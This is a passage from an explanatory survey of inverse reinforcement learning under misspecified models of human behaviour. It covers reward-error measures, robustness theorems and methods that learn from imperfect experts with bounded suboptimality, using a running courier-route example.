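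Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain paths like Alice's and Beth's, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. People gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. This is evidence that the model interprets behaviour much as people do, which is useful if people share the right normative assumptions. The agents were fictional, so the experiment can't show that the interpretations are correct.

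Adding parameters to a standard model can't always account for a specific bias. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver whose limited attention depended on the type of object on the road. Even the combination of reward, noise level, rate of random actions and discount that best fitted 100 simulated drives did not adequately capture the driver's behaviour. A standard model may also miss changes in the expert's behaviour over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on uncertain or suboptimal people assumed a fixed policy, and instead models an expert who is still learning. This matters for demonstrations by novices, who may be much better by the end of a session than at the start.

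Adding a specific bias to the model can improve its predictions without changing the conclusion about what people want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. It extends adversarial IRL, which learns a reward by training a classifier to tell the person's actions from the model's. The standard version assumes that people plan over the whole future. The new version combines several planners that share one reward but look different distances ahead, and weights them according to the situation.

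On held-out episodes, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 54.9% to 64.7% for the pedestrians and from 62.9% to 71.8% for the drivers. The learned reward was consistent with the one from standard adversarial IRL, so the gain seems to have come mostly from a better account of how people plan. The estimated planning depth also correlated with people's reports of their anxiety and impulsivity, which is some outside evidence that it reflects a real trait.

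### Measuring the error in a learned reward

To ask how much harm a wrong behavioural model does, we need a way to measure the error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, provide one. In their framework, the true reward is $R^\star$ and a behavioural model $g$ turns it into the expert's policy, $g(R^\star)$. The observer assumes a different model $f$ and finds a reward $R_h$ that satisfies

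$$f(R_h) = g(R^\star).$$

The model $f$ is "$\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$" if four conditions hold: $R_h$ is always within $\epsilon$ of $R^\star$, the same accuracy holds when $f$ is correct, $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, and the two models differ.

The obvious distance, the numerical difference between two rewards, doesn't work. Doubling a reward changes every number in it but no decision. Conversely, a very small reward and its negative are almost equal numerically, but they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use the STARC distance, which takes three steps:

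1. Remove everything from each reward that has no effect on how it ranks policies, namely potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible next states. This leaves the version of the reward with the smallest overall size.
2. Rescale both rewards to the same length, so that only their direction matters.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between them.

The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so an error of 0.5 means that the learned reward is roughly unrelated to the true one. The STARC distance also limits the loss from pursuing the wrong reward. As a share of the range between the best and worst returns, this loss is at most a constant times the distance.

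For example, suppose the courier can choose among all three routes. If $v$ is 5, then A, B and C are worth −10, −9 and −20. If $v$ is 30, they are worth −10, 16 and −20. B is the best route under both rewards, but the STARC distance between them is about 0.34 because other policies rank differently under each. Tossing a coin each morning between B and C is worse than always taking A if $v$ is 5 (−14.5 on average), but better if $v$ is 30 (−2 on average).

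This example shows why the optimality model does so badly in Skalse and Abate's analysis. An optimal courier takes B every day under either reward, so an observer can't tell the rewards apart and can't guarantee an error below 0.34, even if the assumption of optimality is correct. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises in every environment except those with one state and two actions. If the permitted error is small enough, the optimality model tolerates no misspecification. This result reflects the ordinary ambiguity of optimal behaviour, since the model fails even when the expert makes no mistakes.

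Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy don't have this problem, because a complete policy under either model determines the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate show that each model tolerates exactly those experts who behave as it predicts for some reward within $\epsilon$ of the true one.

### How small errors can become large ones

That condition is very hard to satisfy. A behavioural model is continuous if small changes in the reward produce small changes in the policy. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous. Skalse and Abate prove that under any continuous model, the learned reward can be almost as wrong as possible, no matter how little the expert's policy differs from the one the model predicts.

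For example, suppose only routes A and B are open to the courier and $\beta = 1$. A courier with $v = 4.01$ takes B on 50.25% of days, and one with $v = 3.99$ takes it on 49.75%. Sampling error could easily lead us to infer one reward when the other is true. The two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1, but taking the wrong route loses only a hundredth of a minute's worth of value. The distance is large because STARC measures the loss relative to the range of possible returns, which is also a hundredth of a minute.

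Skalse and Abate show that excluding very small rewards does not prevent such cases, because a large reward may consist almost entirely of shaping, with only a tiny preference underneath. Knowing something about the reward that shaping can't reproduce does help. If route C is open and the observer knows that its extra 10 minutes count against it, that difference sets a scale, and the distance between the rewards with $v = 3.99$ and $v = 4.01$ falls to about 0.001.

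Small errors in the assumed discount factor can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose an agent can go from a start state to a final state either directly or through a middle state, and we change its reward by adding 990 points for entering the middle state and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it. With a discount of 0.99, the two changes cancel out because $990 - 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 0$, so an observer who assumes this discount can't tell the new reward from the old one. If the discount is really 0.98, the change makes the detour 10 points more attractive, and scaling up both numbers makes this difference as large as we like. Skalse and Abate prove that any model whose predictions are unaffected by this kind of change, called potential shaping, has the same problem in every environment where actions matter. However small the error in the discount, no such model can guarantee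 a STARC distance below 0.5.

The same holds for the environment's dynamics, meaning the chances of moving between states. Their example is a grid where a step to the right on slippery ground lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal chances. One reward could give 1 point for each landing, while another could give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per step on slippery ground, so we can't tell them apart from the expert's behaviour there. On dry ground, a step to the right always lands directly to the right, so the first reward gives 1 point for it and the second gives −1.

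A wrong $\beta$, by contrast, is harmless in this framework, because only the product of $\beta$ and the size of the reward matters. Suppose the courier has a $\beta$ of 1, loses 1 point per minute and gains 5.4 for the park. An observer who assumes a $\beta$ of 0.25 and estimates the whole reward will infer a loss of 4 points per minute and a gain of about 21.5 for the park. The park is still worth 5.4 minutes, so the inferred reward leads to the same decisions.

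This result doesn't help in the earlier courier example, because the observer fixed the reward for a minute at −1. The observer can't multiply the whole reward by four, so only the park's weight $v$ can change to make up for the error in $\beta$, and it comes out at 9.5 instead of 5.4. This doesn't change the best route at the original 4-minute gap, but it does at a 7-minute gap. An observer who isn't sure about $\beta$ should therefore use several gaps to estimate the weights of both a minute and the park, and rely only on their ratio.

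Fixing the value of a minute also keeps small false beliefs about travel time from ruining the estimate of $v$, even though these are beliefs about the dynamics, the kind the theorem concerns. If the courier is wrong about route A by one minute, the estimate is off by exactly one minute. Only the value of the park is left to learn, so the enormous additions and subtractions that caused the errors in the other examples are impossible here.

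### How likely the worst cases are

The theorems cover every possible reward, and a single bad pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a model that fails may still work for most rewards. Suppose an observer can name a set that contains the true reward with 95% probability, the model is robust within that set, and the learning algorithm chooses its answer from the set when it can. The learned reward will then be accurate with at least 95% probability. It is hard to make sure that the true reward is in the set, because this usually takes knowledge that the demonstrations don't provide.

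Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They start with a worst case of their own. For any finite set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, there is an expert whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction makes this expert strongly favour tiny ranges around the recorded actions, so a driver might turn the wheel by exactly 12.30 degrees and hardly ever by 12.31. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

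For better-behaved experts, they prove an upper bound on the error. Write $\theta^*$ for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the expert's policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

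The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the assumed model predicts the expert's actions, averaged over the states the expert visits. The bound requires strong log-concavity, meaning that the log-probability of any action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least a fixed amount $c$. Roughly speaking, once raising a parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further makes the action less likely still. Under this condition, improving the behavioural model steadily tightens the bound on the reward error. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself in terms of errors in the discount or the dynamics, which can be very harmful in Skalse and Abate's analysis.

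A valid bound may still be too loose to use. For the courier who thinks that A takes 17 minutes, with $\beta = 0.25$ and a true $v$ of 0, suppose the observer knows only that $v$ is between −6 and 14. The Boltzmann model is then off by 7 minutes, but the bound allows an error of about 29, which is more than the width of the range. The bound is loose because $c$ is tiny, since at the top of the range the courier takes B nearly every day and changes in $v$ hardly affect the choices.

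The experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, simulated agents could aim for a distant goal or settle for a smaller reward on the way. Some underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the size of the bias. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing video game, when the simulated pilots misjudged their engines or were still learning.

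The researchers then collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these people and compared behavioural models ranging from near-optimal to the imitation itself. The reward error fell smoothly as the model got closer to the people's behaviour.

In every one of these experiments, though, the observer had to infer a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. This set of rewards is very restricted, much like the courier's, and excludes the shaping that the negative theorems depend on. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and measure error by numerical difference. They also call log-concavity "rather opaque". It can fail in ordinary cases, such as a three-by-three grid where going up is the best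 action if a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Hong and colleagues, who describe this example, warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

The two analyses are compatible, because misspecification can be disastrous when the reward can take any form but tends to be manageable when a few well-chosen features limit the reward. Anyone using IRL to learn what an expert wants should therefore be cautious about a flexible reward, such as a large neural network, unless other evidence constrains it.

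Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get a stronger guarantee by restricting both the reward and the expert's errors. Their method chooses the environments in which the expert demonstrates, so as to learn a reward that also works elsewhere. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features. The main results assume that the expert follows the maximum entropy model with a known noise level, but an appendix relaxes this. There, the expert may behave as if pursuing a slightly wrong reward, provided it is the same wrong reward in every environment. Up to constant factors, the loss from using the learned reward is then at most

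$$\text{estimation error} + \varepsilon_{\text{mis}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ is the expert's own suboptimality gap in the worst of the environments. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second.

Villin and colleagues also find that a wrong noise level can do some harm. It still amounts to rescaling the reward, but they score policies by their reward plus an entropy bonus, so a reward of the wrong size makes the robot act too randomly or not randomly enough. The loss is at most a constant times the square of the relative error in the noise level.

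Their condition on the expert closely matches the kind of misspecification that Skalse and Abate's theorem permits, so the reassuring result depends on assuming that the misspecification is benign. The mistaken courier meets the condition only as long as the environments differ just in the speed of route B. If route A is closed in some of them, no single reward explains all the courier's choices, and the guarantee no longer applies.

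### What a correct bias model gains

A biased expert can reveal more than an optimal one. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan represented biases as changes to the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for an optimal agent:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big).$$

Replacing the maximum with a softer rule gives a noisy agent. Distorting the probabilities $P$ gives an optimist, a pessimist or someone who overestimates their control over events. Transforming $r$ gives an agent who minds losses more than gains. Lowering $\gamma$ or stopping the calculation after a few steps gives a short-sighted agent.

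They simulated each kind of agent in 20 small random tasks with 64 possible rewards, and gave the observer the correct model of the bias. For every type of bias except the distorted view of gains and losses, at least one setting made the true reward easier to identify than optimal behaviour did. They then tried short-sightedness in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, where the driver had to merge into traffic:

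| Driver's planning horizon (steps) | Log loss (lower is better) | Similarity of inferred and true reward (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward. Guessing among the four rewards would score 1.386, so watching the most far-sighted driver was almost useless. That driver merged between the same two cars whatever the reward. Drivers with shorter horizons did the same unless they cared enough about speed to go off the road and overtake, so their behaviour revealed what they wanted.

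Random noise can be informative for a similar reason. An optimal courier who takes B every day shows only that $v$ is at least 4, but an observer who knows $\beta$ can work out $v$ from the exact probability that a Boltzmann courier takes B. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks Boltzmann behaviour identifies the reward completely while optimal behaviour reveals nothing about it. The proof assumes that the observer knows the exact probabilities, which may take a very long time to estimate. With $\beta = 1$ and $v = 15$, the courier would take A about once in 60,000 days.

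These gains depend on modelling the bias correctly. When the observer treated a biased agent as Boltzmann-rational, the inferred reward could be worse than the observer's guess before seeing any demonstrations. In one grid world, a short-sighted agent walked to a nearby reward because it didn't plan far enough ahead to reach a larger one. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the nearby reward was not much smaller than the distant one.

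The bias model need not be perfect, however. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. The experiments used simulated agents with one bias each, mostly in very small tasks, whereas real people have several biases at once. Still, the results suggest that an observer with limited time should find out what kind of mistake the expert makes before measuring it precisely.

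The choice of situations also matters. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses how to infer the weight people give to each kind of error from yes-or-no decisions they make without knowing all the facts. If an inspector sees only parts that are obviously sound or obviously broken, the decisions don't show which mistake the inspector considers worse, but decisions about doubtful parts do. The paper proves that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that this uncertainty can make it possible to identify the exact preferences of people who decide suboptimally. For the courier, the most useful days are those when A and B seem about equally good.

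## Learning when the expert's shortfall has a known limit

The courier who believes that route A takes 17 minutes places no value on the park, and so loses four minutes a day by taking route B. Suppose an observer does not know about this belief but knows that the courier's choices lose at most four minutes' worth of value a day. The observer can conclude that $v$, the value of the park in minutes, is at least 0. This conclusion is weak but true, whereas the standard behavioural models all put $v$ at 4 or more.

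A limit on the suboptimality gap works whatever the cause of the expert's mistakes. The observer keeps exactly the rewards under which the expert's gap is within the limit. The main difficulty is justifying the choice of limit.

### One optimal expert and some weaker ones

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) consider a favourable case in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer has demonstrations from one optimal expert and several weaker ones, and knows an upper limit on how far each weaker expert falls short of optimal. Their example is a racing company that can watch professionals, test drivers and young drivers from its development programme.

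In the simplest case, the experts choose once between two actions, $A_1$ and $A_2$, with rewards $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, so each reward function is a point $(x, y)$ in the unit square. The optimal expert takes $A_1$, and a weaker expert, whose gap is at most 0.2, takes $A_2$.

| Experts observed | Condition on the rewards | Share of the square that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert only | $x \ge y$ | 0.50 |
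| Both experts | $0 \le x - y \le 0.2$ | 0.18 |
| Weaker expert only | $x - y \le 0.2$ | 0.68 |

The weaker expert's limit removes a triangle with two sides of 0.8 and an area of 0.32, which accounts for both of the lower rows. Without the optimal expert, almost three quarters of the remaining rewards favour $A_2$, the action that the weaker expert took. The limit is only an upper bound on the expert's shortfall, so that action may still be optimal.

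An optimal courier who takes B shows only that $v$ is at least 4. A weaker colleague can provide an upper bound. If the colleague takes A and loses at most three minutes' worth of value by doing so, then $v - 4 \le 3$, so $v$ lies between 4 and 7.

The general rule follows from the recipe for feasible rewards, in which the observer may attach a penalty $C(s,a)$ of any size to each action the optimal expert never takes. A weaker expert who takes such an action pays the penalty, and the discounted total of these payments is exactly that expert's gap. Poiani and colleagues therefore get one linear constraint for each weaker expert $i$ and each starting state $s'$:

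$$\sum_{s} d^{\,i}_{s'}(s) \sum_{a:\,\pi^E(a \mid s)=0} \pi^i(a \mid s)\, C(s,a) \;\le\; \xi_i.$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the limit, and $d^{\,i}_{s'}(s)$ is the discounted number of visits that expert $i$ makes to state $s$ after starting in $s'$. A weaker expert adds little information about the reward if they seldom depart from the optimal expert's choices, and none if they never do. If the colleague takes A on only one day in five, the average loss is $(v-4)/5$, and the same limit of three minutes means $v$ can be at most 19 instead of 7.

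Rare choices also take many samples to estimate. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, finding the feasible set takes at least as many samples with the weaker experts as without them. Let $p$ be the smallest nonzero probability with which any weaker expert takes an action. If the largest limit $\xi$ is below $p$, there are tasks where the number of samples must grow with $\xi^2/p^3$, so halving $p$ multiplies it by eight.

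The fall from 0.50 to 0.18 is also less informative than it looks. The reward $(1, 0)$ violates the weaker expert's limit and $(0.2, 0)$ satisfies it, but the second is the first divided by five, so both lead to the same decisions. In any task, if a reward makes the optimal expert optimal, shrinking it far enough brings every other expert's gap under its limit. An upper limit therefore gives no information about which policies are better than others until something else fixes the scale. The courier's ceiling of 7 is informative because the observer has set the value of a minute at $-1$.

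### Grading rewards by how badly they fit

A feasible set either includes a reward or excludes it, without measuring how close an excluded reward comes to fitting the expert's behavior. Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who could have cake or soup but eats a muffin. Two candidate rewards both give 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup, but the first gives 0.99 for the muffin and the second gives 0. If the person is optimal, both rewards are wrong and the feasible set excludes both, even though the muffin is a very good choice under the first and a terrible one under the second.

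Their remedy is to score each reward by how far it misses. For an optimal expert, the score is simply the expert's gap under that reward, 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second. For an expert whose gap lies somewhere between $L$ and $U$, it is the distance from the gap to that range:

$$\text{misfit}(R) = \min_{x \in [L,U]} \big|\,\text{gap}_R(\pi^E) - x\,\big|.$$

Suppose a courier takes B, and the observer knows that this choice falls short of optimal by between one and three minutes' worth of value. Any $v$ from 1 to 3 fits. A $v$ of 0 would make the gap 4, which is 1 above the upper limit. A $v$ of 10 would make the courier optimal, so the gap would be 0, which is 1 below the lower limit.

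Grading makes the problem much easier to solve with limited data. Imagine a task with a million equally likely starting states and one choice between two actions in each. The second action always earns 0, and the first earns the same unknown amount $\theta$, between $-1$ and 1, in every state. If an optimal expert always takes the first action, $\theta$ must be at least 0. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, $\theta$ must be exactly 0. An observer who wants the exact feasible set must therefore check all million states, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that a known range for the gap doesn't remove this difficulty. The score avoids it because one deviation has little effect on the gap, which is only one millionth when $\theta = 1$.

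The algorithm takes one candidate reward at a time. It explores the environment to estimate the highest possible return under that reward, subtracts the average return of the demonstrations, and accepts the candidate if its misfit is below a chosen threshold. The number of samples guaranteed to be enough is the same for optimal and suboptimal experts.

An observer who has only recordings and can't explore can't always determine the best achievable return, because it may depend on actions that nobody in the recordings took. If no courier has ever tried a certain side street, it could be a shortcut that makes every recorded trip look poor, and more recordings of the usual routes wouldn't show whether it is. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably estimate the misfit in such cases, and they replace it with the best and worst values consistent with the data.

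### Several imperfect experts and no optimal one

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (May 2026), Kim and colleagues do not assume an optimal expert. Each of $K$ experts comes with an occupancy measure $d_k$ and a declared limit $\varepsilon_k$ on its shortfall, and the observer keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. To give the limits a scale, they require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions. They also scale each occupancy measure to add up to 1, so no shortfall can exceed 1.

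In the two-action case, the weaker expert who takes $A_2$ leaves 0.68 of the square. Adding another imperfect expert, who takes $A_1$ with a limit of 0.1, reduces this to 0.275. In the courier example, suppose one colleague takes A with a limit of three minutes and another takes B with a limit of one minute. Together, their choices put $v$ between 3 and 7, even though the observer doesn't know whether either of them chose the better route.

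A linear program can handle all the limits together. A reward $r$ belongs to the joint set exactly when some function $V$ of the state satisfies

$$V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,V(s) - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a) \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every expert } k,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the starting distribution. The first condition makes $V$ at least as large as the best value anyone can achieve from each state. The second then compares that ceiling with what each expert earned. One $V$ serves for all the experts, because the best achievable return depends on the reward and not on who is being judged.

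Adding an expert never enlarges the set of surviving rewards, and it shrinks the set exactly when some reward in it gives the new expert a gap above the declared limit. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that guarantees the set shrinks. The limit must be below a threshold, which is the share of time the new expert spends on state-action pairs that no earlier expert visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. With 100 pairs already visited and a new expert who spends a fifth of the time on unvisited pairs, the threshold is only 0.002, partly because the rewards have to add up to 1.

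### How imperfect experts can reveal the optimal policy

Two theorems describe how close the joint set comes to the set an optimal expert would give. Both measure the error as the truly optimal policy's largest gap under any surviving reward, so an error of zero means that every surviving reward makes that policy optimal.

The first theorem bounds the error using any weighted average of the experts' occupancy measures. The error is at most the total absolute difference between that average and the optimal occupancy measure, plus the average of the experts' limits under the same weights. For example, with one expert whose occupancy measure differs from the optimal one by a total of 0.2 and whose limit is 0.05, the error is at most 0.25. The result is reassuring but unsurprising, since the bound is small only when the experts, or their weighted average, behave almost optimally.

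The second theorem is more interesting because it does not require the expert to be close to optimal. Suppose a route D takes 17 minutes and passes the same park as B. D is never the best route, because B also passes the park and arrives three minutes sooner. If $v$ is 4 or more, B is the best route and a courier who takes D has a gap of 3. If $v$ is below 4, A is the best route and the gap is $7 - v$, which is more than 3. An observer who knows that this courier's gap is at most 3 can conclude that $v$ is at least 4, which is also what the observer would learn from an optimal courier who takes B.

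The theorem generalises this argument. Call a reward wrong if the truly optimal policy has a gap of more than $\delta$ under it. To rule out a wrong reward, there must be an expert that meets two conditions. First, the expert's gap must be within $\delta$ of the declared limit under some reward for which the truly optimal policy is optimal. Second, switching from that reward to the wrong one must raise the optimal policy's return by more than it raises the expert's. The expert's gap then exceeds the limit under the wrong reward. If such an expert exists for every wrong reward, the error is at most $\delta$. Kim and colleagues show that, under a slightly stronger condition, a finite number of experts is enough.

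This kind of coverage requires tight limits. If the observer allows the courier on route D a gap of 5 instead of 3, the conclusion weakens to $v \ge 2$. An overestimated limit never excludes the true reward, and in that sense Poiani and colleagues are right that even a crude overestimate is acceptable. But with such a limit, an expert far from optimal adds little information about the reward.

### Why averaging the evidence can fail

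The usual alternative is to fit one reward to all the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues prove that the error of two such estimators can stay large even when the closeness theorem guarantees that the joint set's error is arbitrarily small.

Their first example concerns maximum entropy IRL. One expert takes the right action almost every time, and many others always take the wrong one. The poor experts have a limit of 1, the largest possible gap, so their constraints exclude nothing from the joint set. The maximum entropy estimator gives each expert a noise parameter $\beta$ based on the declared limit, but then adds up all the experts' log-likelihoods. With enough poor experts, the sum favours the wrong action. If the good expert has a $\beta$ of 10 and each poor one has 0.1, then by the formula in the proof, 204 poor experts are enough to make the wrong action look better by at least half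 of the largest possible difference. An analyst could avoid this by discarding experts whose limits exclude nothing, but would need to recognise them first.

In the second example, an estimator learns from rankings. A good expert always takes the best of three actions, two mediocre experts mostly take the second-best, and a bad one takes the worst. The estimator is given three comparisons, which rank the good expert and each mediocre one above the bad one. Two of the three favour the second-best action, so the estimator gives that action all the reward. If it were also told that the good expert did better than each mediocre one, it would give all the reward to the best action.

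### Choosing one reward from the set

A robot needs a single reward to plan, but Kim and colleagues warn that a solver may return a constant reward, which satisfies every limit on the expert's shortfall.

Nearly constant rewards are more dangerous. Mixing any reward, however wrong, with a constant one preserves its ranking of policies but shrinks all its gaps. With enough weight on the constant reward, the gaps fall below any limits greater than zero. For example, suppose the true reward is 1 for $A_1$ and 0 for $A_2$, and an expert who always takes $A_1$ has a declared limit of 0.1. The reward $(0.45, 0.55)$ gives this expert a gap of exactly 0.1, so it stays in the set. A robot that maximised it would always take $A_2$ and earn a true reward of 0.

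This is consistent with the closeness theorem, which guarantees an error of at most 0.1 here. The theorem limits how badly the optimal policy can score under a surviving reward, but not how badly a robot can do by pursuing that reward, so a good result depends on how the observer chooses a reward from the set.

Kim and colleagues offer three aids. The first uses comparisons between experts, when they are available, to require that one expert's return exceed another's by at least a stated margin. If expert 1 beats expert 2 by at least 0.1 and expert 2 beats expert 3 by at least 0.2, then the best and worst policies must differ in return by at least 0.3 under every remaining reward. This rules out the constant reward and rewards too close to it.

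The second is to discourage actions that no expert tried, by requiring $V$ to exceed the value of those actions by at least a margin $\delta$. On its own this can fail, because $V$ only has to be an upper bound. A solver can raise $V$ enough to create the margin everywhere, so the constant reward remains a solution whenever $\delta$ is no larger than the smallest declared limit.

The third is to pick a baseline policy that is much worse than the experts, such as acting at random, and choose the surviving reward under which the experts' average return exceeds the baseline's by the most. In the two-action example, with a coin toss as the baseline, this gives $(1, 0)$, the true reward. The baseline adds another assumption about quality, but it is often easy to defend. For example, most observers would accept that a courier does better than someone who picks streets at random.

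### A grid world and a tool-use test

The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each of which can carry an agent from its entrance to an exit elsewhere. The optimal policy knows the right action at every entrance. The simulated experts knew only some of the portals and ignored the rest. Kim and colleagues recorded 100 runs of 40 steps from each expert, chose a reward by comparison with a baseline, and measured the optimal policy's gap under it. The figures are averages over 20 random maps:

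| What the experts know | Method | Gap with 1 expert | Gap with 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new expert knows one more portal | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new expert knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each expert knows one different portal | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each expert knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

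In the upper half of the table, both methods improve because the twentieth expert knows every portal and is therefore optimal. The lower half tests coverage, since the experts there don't get better but together the 20 know all the portals. The method that uses the declared limits learns a nearly correct reward from their combined knowledge. Maximum entropy hardly improves, because it fits what the experts do most often, and at any given entrance 19 of the 20 don't know the right action.

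The comparison puts maximum entropy at some disadvantage. Kim and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 for every expert and fixed the total size of the reward, so the method couldn't rescale the reward to make up for a wrong $\beta$. The method based on limits also had a baseline policy to learn from. The experiment measured the gap under one chosen reward, whereas the theorems concern the worst reward in the set, so the good results depend partly on how that reward was chosen.

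The second experiment tested a version of the method for tasks too large for a linear program. This version replaces the hard constraints with penalties and the table of rewards with a neural network. The task was to answer arithmetic questions by writing a chain of one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. Each of five simulated experts knew one tool and wrote a dummy name in place of the others. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers on 2,000 questions. They checked how often it scored the correct answer higher than one with a single wrong tool.

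The model preferred the correct answer 63.7% of the time with one expert and 75.2% with all five. Its win rate averaged 70.2% across the different numbers of experts, compared with 32.3% for maximum entropy. Maximum entropy therefore did worse than a constant reward, which would score 50% according to Kim and colleagues.

The test's design favoured the new method because the baseline, an answer with the dummy name in every call, made the same mistake as the experts. Subtracting the baseline from the experts' average therefore removed all the mistakes and left only the correct calls. Human experts seldom make errors that an observer can subtract so cleanly. A fairer test would give each expert plausible errors of their own, such as multiplying when the question calls for a power.

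### Who supplies the limit?

Both theorems assume that the declared limits don't exclude the true reward. Each expert's limit must therefore be at least as large as their shortfall under that reward, which nobody can calculate without knowing the reward.

Sometimes knowledge about the expert can stand in for knowledge of the reward. Poiani and colleagues consider an expert who pursues the right reward and plans perfectly, but with a wrong model of the environment or a different discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is then at most

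$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\,\lVert P(\cdot \mid s,a) - P_i(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{2\,|\gamma - \gamma'|}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')},$$

where $P_i$ is the expert's model and $\gamma'$ is the expert's discount factor. These limits hold for every reward, so they avoid the circle.

The limits these formulas give are often too loose to help. With $\gamma = 0.9$, no policy can earn more than 10, so a limit of 10 or more rules nothing out. The limit is about 1.8, which is useful, for an expert who discounts at 0.89, but it is 10 for one who discounts at 0.8 and 10.8 for one who misjudges a single probability by three percentage points. Because the formulas have to cover every task, a direct calculation for the specific task usually gives a tighter limit. If the courier may overestimate route A's time by up to seven minutes, and makes no other mistake,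 taking B loses at most seven minutes' worth of value. This gives $v \ge -3$, the same answer as modelling the false belief.

An outside score can also provide a limit on the expert's shortfall, if it measures what the expert cares about. The estimate that excessive caution reduces a football team's wins by about 0.4 a year could serve as a limit for coaches, but only if they care about nothing except winning.

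In practice, then, someone will often have to guess the limit. Guessing too high widens the range of possible rewards but keeps the true one in it, while guessing too low can exclude the true reward. Suppose the park is really worth 12 minutes. One courier takes B, which is optimal, and a colleague takes A and loses eight minutes' worth of value. If the depot manager says the colleague is within three minutes of optimal, the observer concludes that the park is worth between 4 and 7 minutes. That range looks precise, and nothing in the calculation suggests that the true value lies outside it. A robot that uses the midpoint will not make a ten-minute detour past a park, though the first courier would.

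A wrong limit sometimes produces a contradiction, which warns the observer. For example, if the manager declares the courier on route D to be within two minutes of optimal, no value of $v$ fits, because route B is always three minutes better. This contradiction arises only because the observer has fixed the value of a minute. In the general set of rewards that Kim and colleagues use, upper limits never contradict each other, because a constant reward satisfies them all, even if every limit is zero. The program therefore always finds an answer, even when the limits are wrong.

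A known lower limit $L > 0$ on the expert's shortfall rules out the constant reward, which gives the expert a gap of zero. It also rules out nearly constant rewards. In the two-action case, if the expert who takes $A_2$ has a gap between 0.1 and 0.2, the rewards that fit cover 0.085 of the square, compared with 0.68 for the upper limit alone, and all of them favour $A_1$. Knowing that an expert is suboptimal can therefore reveal the right action even when no optimal expert is available. If someone claims that a second expert, who also takes $A_2$, is within 0.05 of optimal, no reward fits both claims, so at least one of them is false.

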